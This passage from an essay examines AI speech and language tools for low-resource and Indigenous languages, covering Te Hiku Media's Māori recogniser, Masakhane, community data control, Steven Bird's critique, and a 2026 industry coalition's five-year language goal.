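The label "low-resource" hides this difference. *Not always about you* (2022) notes that researchers have applied it to both Finnish, which millions of people use for everything, and Seneca, which has a handful of fluent speakers. A Javanese speaker who wants a better search engine needs a tool that works, but a Cherokee teacher may not want a tool to do the job even if it works perfectly.

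Deaf New Zealanders worry about accuracy and control. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) quotes Catherine Greenwood, chair of the board responsible for the language, as saying that AI errors carry a very high risk in health care and in court. The board wants more Deaf people involved in building the technology.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has archived its broadcasts since 1990. To train a speech recogniser it also needed recordings with matching text, so it asked the public to read sentences aloud. More than 2,500 people contributed over 300 hours of speech in ten days, according to Lee in an article from the chip company Nvidia, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

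In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) describe their own work on a speech recogniser. The share of words it got wrong fell from 27% to 10% as the team increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and moved to a newer type of network. Two or three language specialists read the transcripts from each new version, and the team puts it into use only if they agree.

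The specialists once rejected a new version of the recogniser because it could no longer handle the local accent. The engineers had fixed a fault that made it lose track of what was being said when a second person spoke, and the error rate had improved. But Māori speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, while the new one turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of added English recordings, in which an "h" sound is usually spelled "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between the two languages. This solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. A developer who checked only the average error rate would have released the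 faulty version, and the people affected would have been the station's own listeners.

Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku releases its tools under a "kaitiakitanga" (guardianship) licence, which forbids using them for discrimination or surveillance. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), a set of slides from Te Hiku, lists building Māori skills and returning benefits to the community that the data came from among the licence's aims.

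The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes a newer project, a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect that a master's student built under the supervision of Te Taka Keegan. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026) notes that ChatGPT already writes fluent Māori, but in the standard form that schools and television use. Keegan has decided not to release the dialect voice publicly and is discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians. A company has donated a year of hosting and computing, IEEE Spectrum reports, but someone will have to pay for them after that.

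### Masakhane

Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages, has mostly chosen to publish its work openly. By 2020 its members had built and tested translation systems for more than 30 languages, and people had judged the output for about a third of them. In 2021 they published a set of news articles in ten languages. Native speakers had marked the names of people, places and organisations in the articles, which researchers use to test whether a program can pick out names, a basic step in searching and sorting text.

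A community can run a project itself and still depend on others for permission to use text. The speakers who did this work did not own all the text they used. Much of the training material for the translation systems came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications that researchers are no longer allowed to use, and the news articles came from publishers.

Masakhane's datasets are open, so anyone from a student in Kampala to Google can build on them, but the volunteers have little say in what those users build. Te Hiku can refuse a company access to its recordings, but this also keeps outside researchers from freely checking or reusing them.

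### Large companies, regional models and community control

Large AI companies want to serve as many languages as possible with the same general models. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic as saying that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". She said Anthropic can't deliver the benefits it hopes for in health and education until it fixes this. Google is paying for Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India.

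Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop (2024) that Google's and OpenAI's tools pronounced Māori so badly that no proficient speaker could have been involved. Google addresses this, at least in India, by recording with local partners. That should improve quality, but it doesn't settle who controls the recordings or who profits from them, and companies still decide which languages are worth the effort.

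Universities, governments and nonprofits in the Global South often prefer regional models. Stanford HAI says these cover perhaps 10 to 20 low-resource languages, and that their builders hope they will represent local cultures better. One example is Latam-GPT, from Chile's national AI centre. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a free, open model that includes Mapuche, Rapanui, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Quechua alongside Spanish and Portuguese, and contrasts it with commercial systems that "extract and commodify".

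The best general models usually work better than a country's own model. Supporters of national models can reply that a country can keep running an open model if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws. This is a good reason for a country to have its own model, but a weaker one for a minority within that country, because a Mapuche speaker may have no more say over a model built in Santiago than over one built in San Francisco.

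Advocates of community control focus first on data. In an interview for *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig describes information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own. Craig argues that it should stay under Māori control because its value leaves the community when companies take it. The First Peoples’ Cultural Council's *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization* comes with ten questions that communities can ask a company that wants their language data.

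Few communities have a radio station with three decades of recordings, let alone a team of engineers. Te Hiku is addressing this through Papa Reo, a seven-year project with government funding. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it will let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools and keep their data. LMU, a university in Los Angeles, reported on a workshop where a participant named Maillet similarly asked outsiders to provide technology and training, then let the community lead. Te Hiku built its own speech recogniser first with Mozilla's software and later with Nvidia's, so a community can control its data without developing all the technology itself.

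Deciding who gets to consent is harder. One person interviewed by The Spinoff said that information about a family or tribe is collective, so no individual can own it. Three tribes can perhaps agree on a guardian for a dialect, but it is hard to see who could choose one for 31 million Igbo speakers.

### Steven Bird's argument

Steven Bird, a linguist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, doubts that most languages need this kind of technology. The argument in Bird (2024), in *Must NLP be Extractive?*, runs as follows:

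1. About 500 languages have institutions behind them, such as schools and a standard spelling. The other 6,500 or so are mainly spoken and serve local purposes.
2. People who speak a local language deal with outsiders in a "contact language", usually a variety of one of the 500.
3. Speech recognition and translation should therefore concentrate on contact languages, including the regional accents and grammar that current products handle badly.
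4. For local languages, technology should help people talk to and learn from one another, and should not stand between them.

Bird describes a scholar who imagined an app that would translate between a woman in Switzerland and her Yoruba-speaking grandmother in Nigeria, so that the woman could learn the family's cooking. Bird asked which of more than 20 dialects the app would use, and what it would do with ingredients that have no English name. The woman turned out to speak some Yoruba already and to want to learn more. A program that supplied an occasional missing word would suit her better than one that interpreted for her.

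Bird tried something similar in Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. He led eight residents in turn around the same 18 places, and they explained each one in the local language, Kunwinjku. The recordings last an hour and 41 minutes, stay in the community, and make sense only to someone standing in the right spot. They are meant to prompt newcomers to go back to the residents with questions. People enjoyed the tours partly because nobody had to write, as a recent official spelling had made many of them afraid of making mistakes.

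Bird thinks each community has to work out what role language plays there before anyone builds anything. He therefore rejects the demand that his approach scale to thousands of languages, though critics will object that it can't. His position is consistent, but it gives funders no guidance on what to pay for next.

A more serious objection is that some speakers want the tools Bird would withhold. The Indonesians in the survey rated search in their regional languages above everything else, and speakers of threatened languages rated it higher still. Bird writes that people ask an elder rather than look things up in an oral language, and he could fairly answer that the survey reached educated people online, many of whom speak large languages. But his evidence comes from one very small settlement, and his plan leaves out anyone who doesn't speak a contact language well, such as some older people.

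Even if Bird is right, companies still have a lot to do. Gemma 4 lists more than 140 languages, which is less than a third of 500. And Lingala, the language of the farmer in Kinshasa, is itself a contact language, so Bird's argument doesn't justify serving it badly.

### Language loss and revival

According to a Pulitzer Center article on Te Hiku, large language models are accelerating language loss, as colonisation did before them. The proposed explanation is that companies support only profitable languages, so people who rely on their products at work have to use a dominant language.

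The first half of this is well supported, and people in Africa and Asia did write to Copilot in English more than their knowledge of English would predict. But a language dies when parents stop speaking it to their children, and someone can write to a chatbot in English all day and still speak Yoruba at home. The article doesn't measure whether AI changes what families speak. Most of the known decline also has older causes. Māori, for example, declined fastest between 1900 and 1950, according to Leoni and colleagues.

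AI could also damage a language that people still speak. A learner with few other texts could pick up the mistakes in machine-translated web pages. This fear is reasonable, but Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), which warns about such pages, offers no evidence about learners.

The evidence for revival is no better. Te Hiku has a program that gives learners feedback on individual letters when they read a sentence aloud, and the University of Waikato predicts that its voice will ensure that future generations grow up hearing their own dialects. These tools may well be useful, but neither organisation reports how many people became speakers because of them. Teaching a language is hard even with human teachers. Feakins (2026) reports that decades of efforts to revive Canada's Indigenous languages through education have had mixed success.

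Researchers could test both claims by giving a pronunciation program to randomly chosen language classes and, a year later, comparing how much pupils with and without the program use the language outside class. If pupils with the program spoke less with their grandparents because they practised with a phone instead, the program would do harm even if their pronunciation improved.

### The commitment of September 2026

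On September 21, 2026, 60 organisations announced a shared five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI models to use AI "in their own language and voice". The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, who include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, the World Bank and Senegal's digital ministry, but not Te Hiku Media.

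The signatories plan to share language data, build benchmarks, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent. They gave themselves a year to work out the coalition's structure and governance. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each member has promised and that the Gates Foundation may nudge members to fill gaps. The announcement describes no penalty for failing to deliver. CODI (2026), one of the signatories and itself a coalition, says that scale matters only with follow-through and calls on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

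The plan has much in common with the three recommendations that Stanford HAI made in 2025.

| Stanford's recommendation | The joint commitment |
|---|---|
| Invest in low-resource languages, including subsidised computing and research on data | Members contribute their own resources; the text names no amounts |
| Do research together with communities, who may co-own the results | Invest in local organisations so that value returns through local ownership |
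| Create ownership rules that give developers access and protect the people who supply data | Open licences, together with consent and data sovereignty |

The commitment adds a target, a deadline and a promise to measure progress. Both documents leave the conflict over ownership unresolved. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the commitment, calls for non-proprietary data to be open to every builder, but also for respect for data sovereignty. Te Hiku's licence exists so that the organisation can refuse some builders. The text doesn't say whether a community that wants the same terms can take part without giving up that right.

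"Able to use" is also undefined. If named coverage is enough, companies could come close to the goal by adding languages to a menu. A stricter test would require working coverage, meaning that a person can ask a spoken question about an ordinary problem and get an answer that is right often enough to act on. The Gates Foundation itself supplied a good test question when it warned that a model could interpret a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken as saying that she has thrown away water. For each language, the coalition could publish a pass mark, today's scores and a set of such questions written by speakers, so that nobody can choose an easier test in 2031.

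If the 3.4 billion people have internet access at the Global South's average rate of 65.7%, only about 2.2 billion of them could use even a perfect assistant. The commitment says that connectivity, electricity and cheap devices also need attention, but sets no target for them.

A target that counts people also gives members little reason to work on small languages. Three thousand languages with 5,000 speakers each would add up to 15 million people, less than half of one per cent of the goal. The coalition could meet its target without serving any of them. Bird might not object to that, and some of those communities might prefer to be left alone. The others would need a separate count, for each language, of who asked for a tool and who got one that works.
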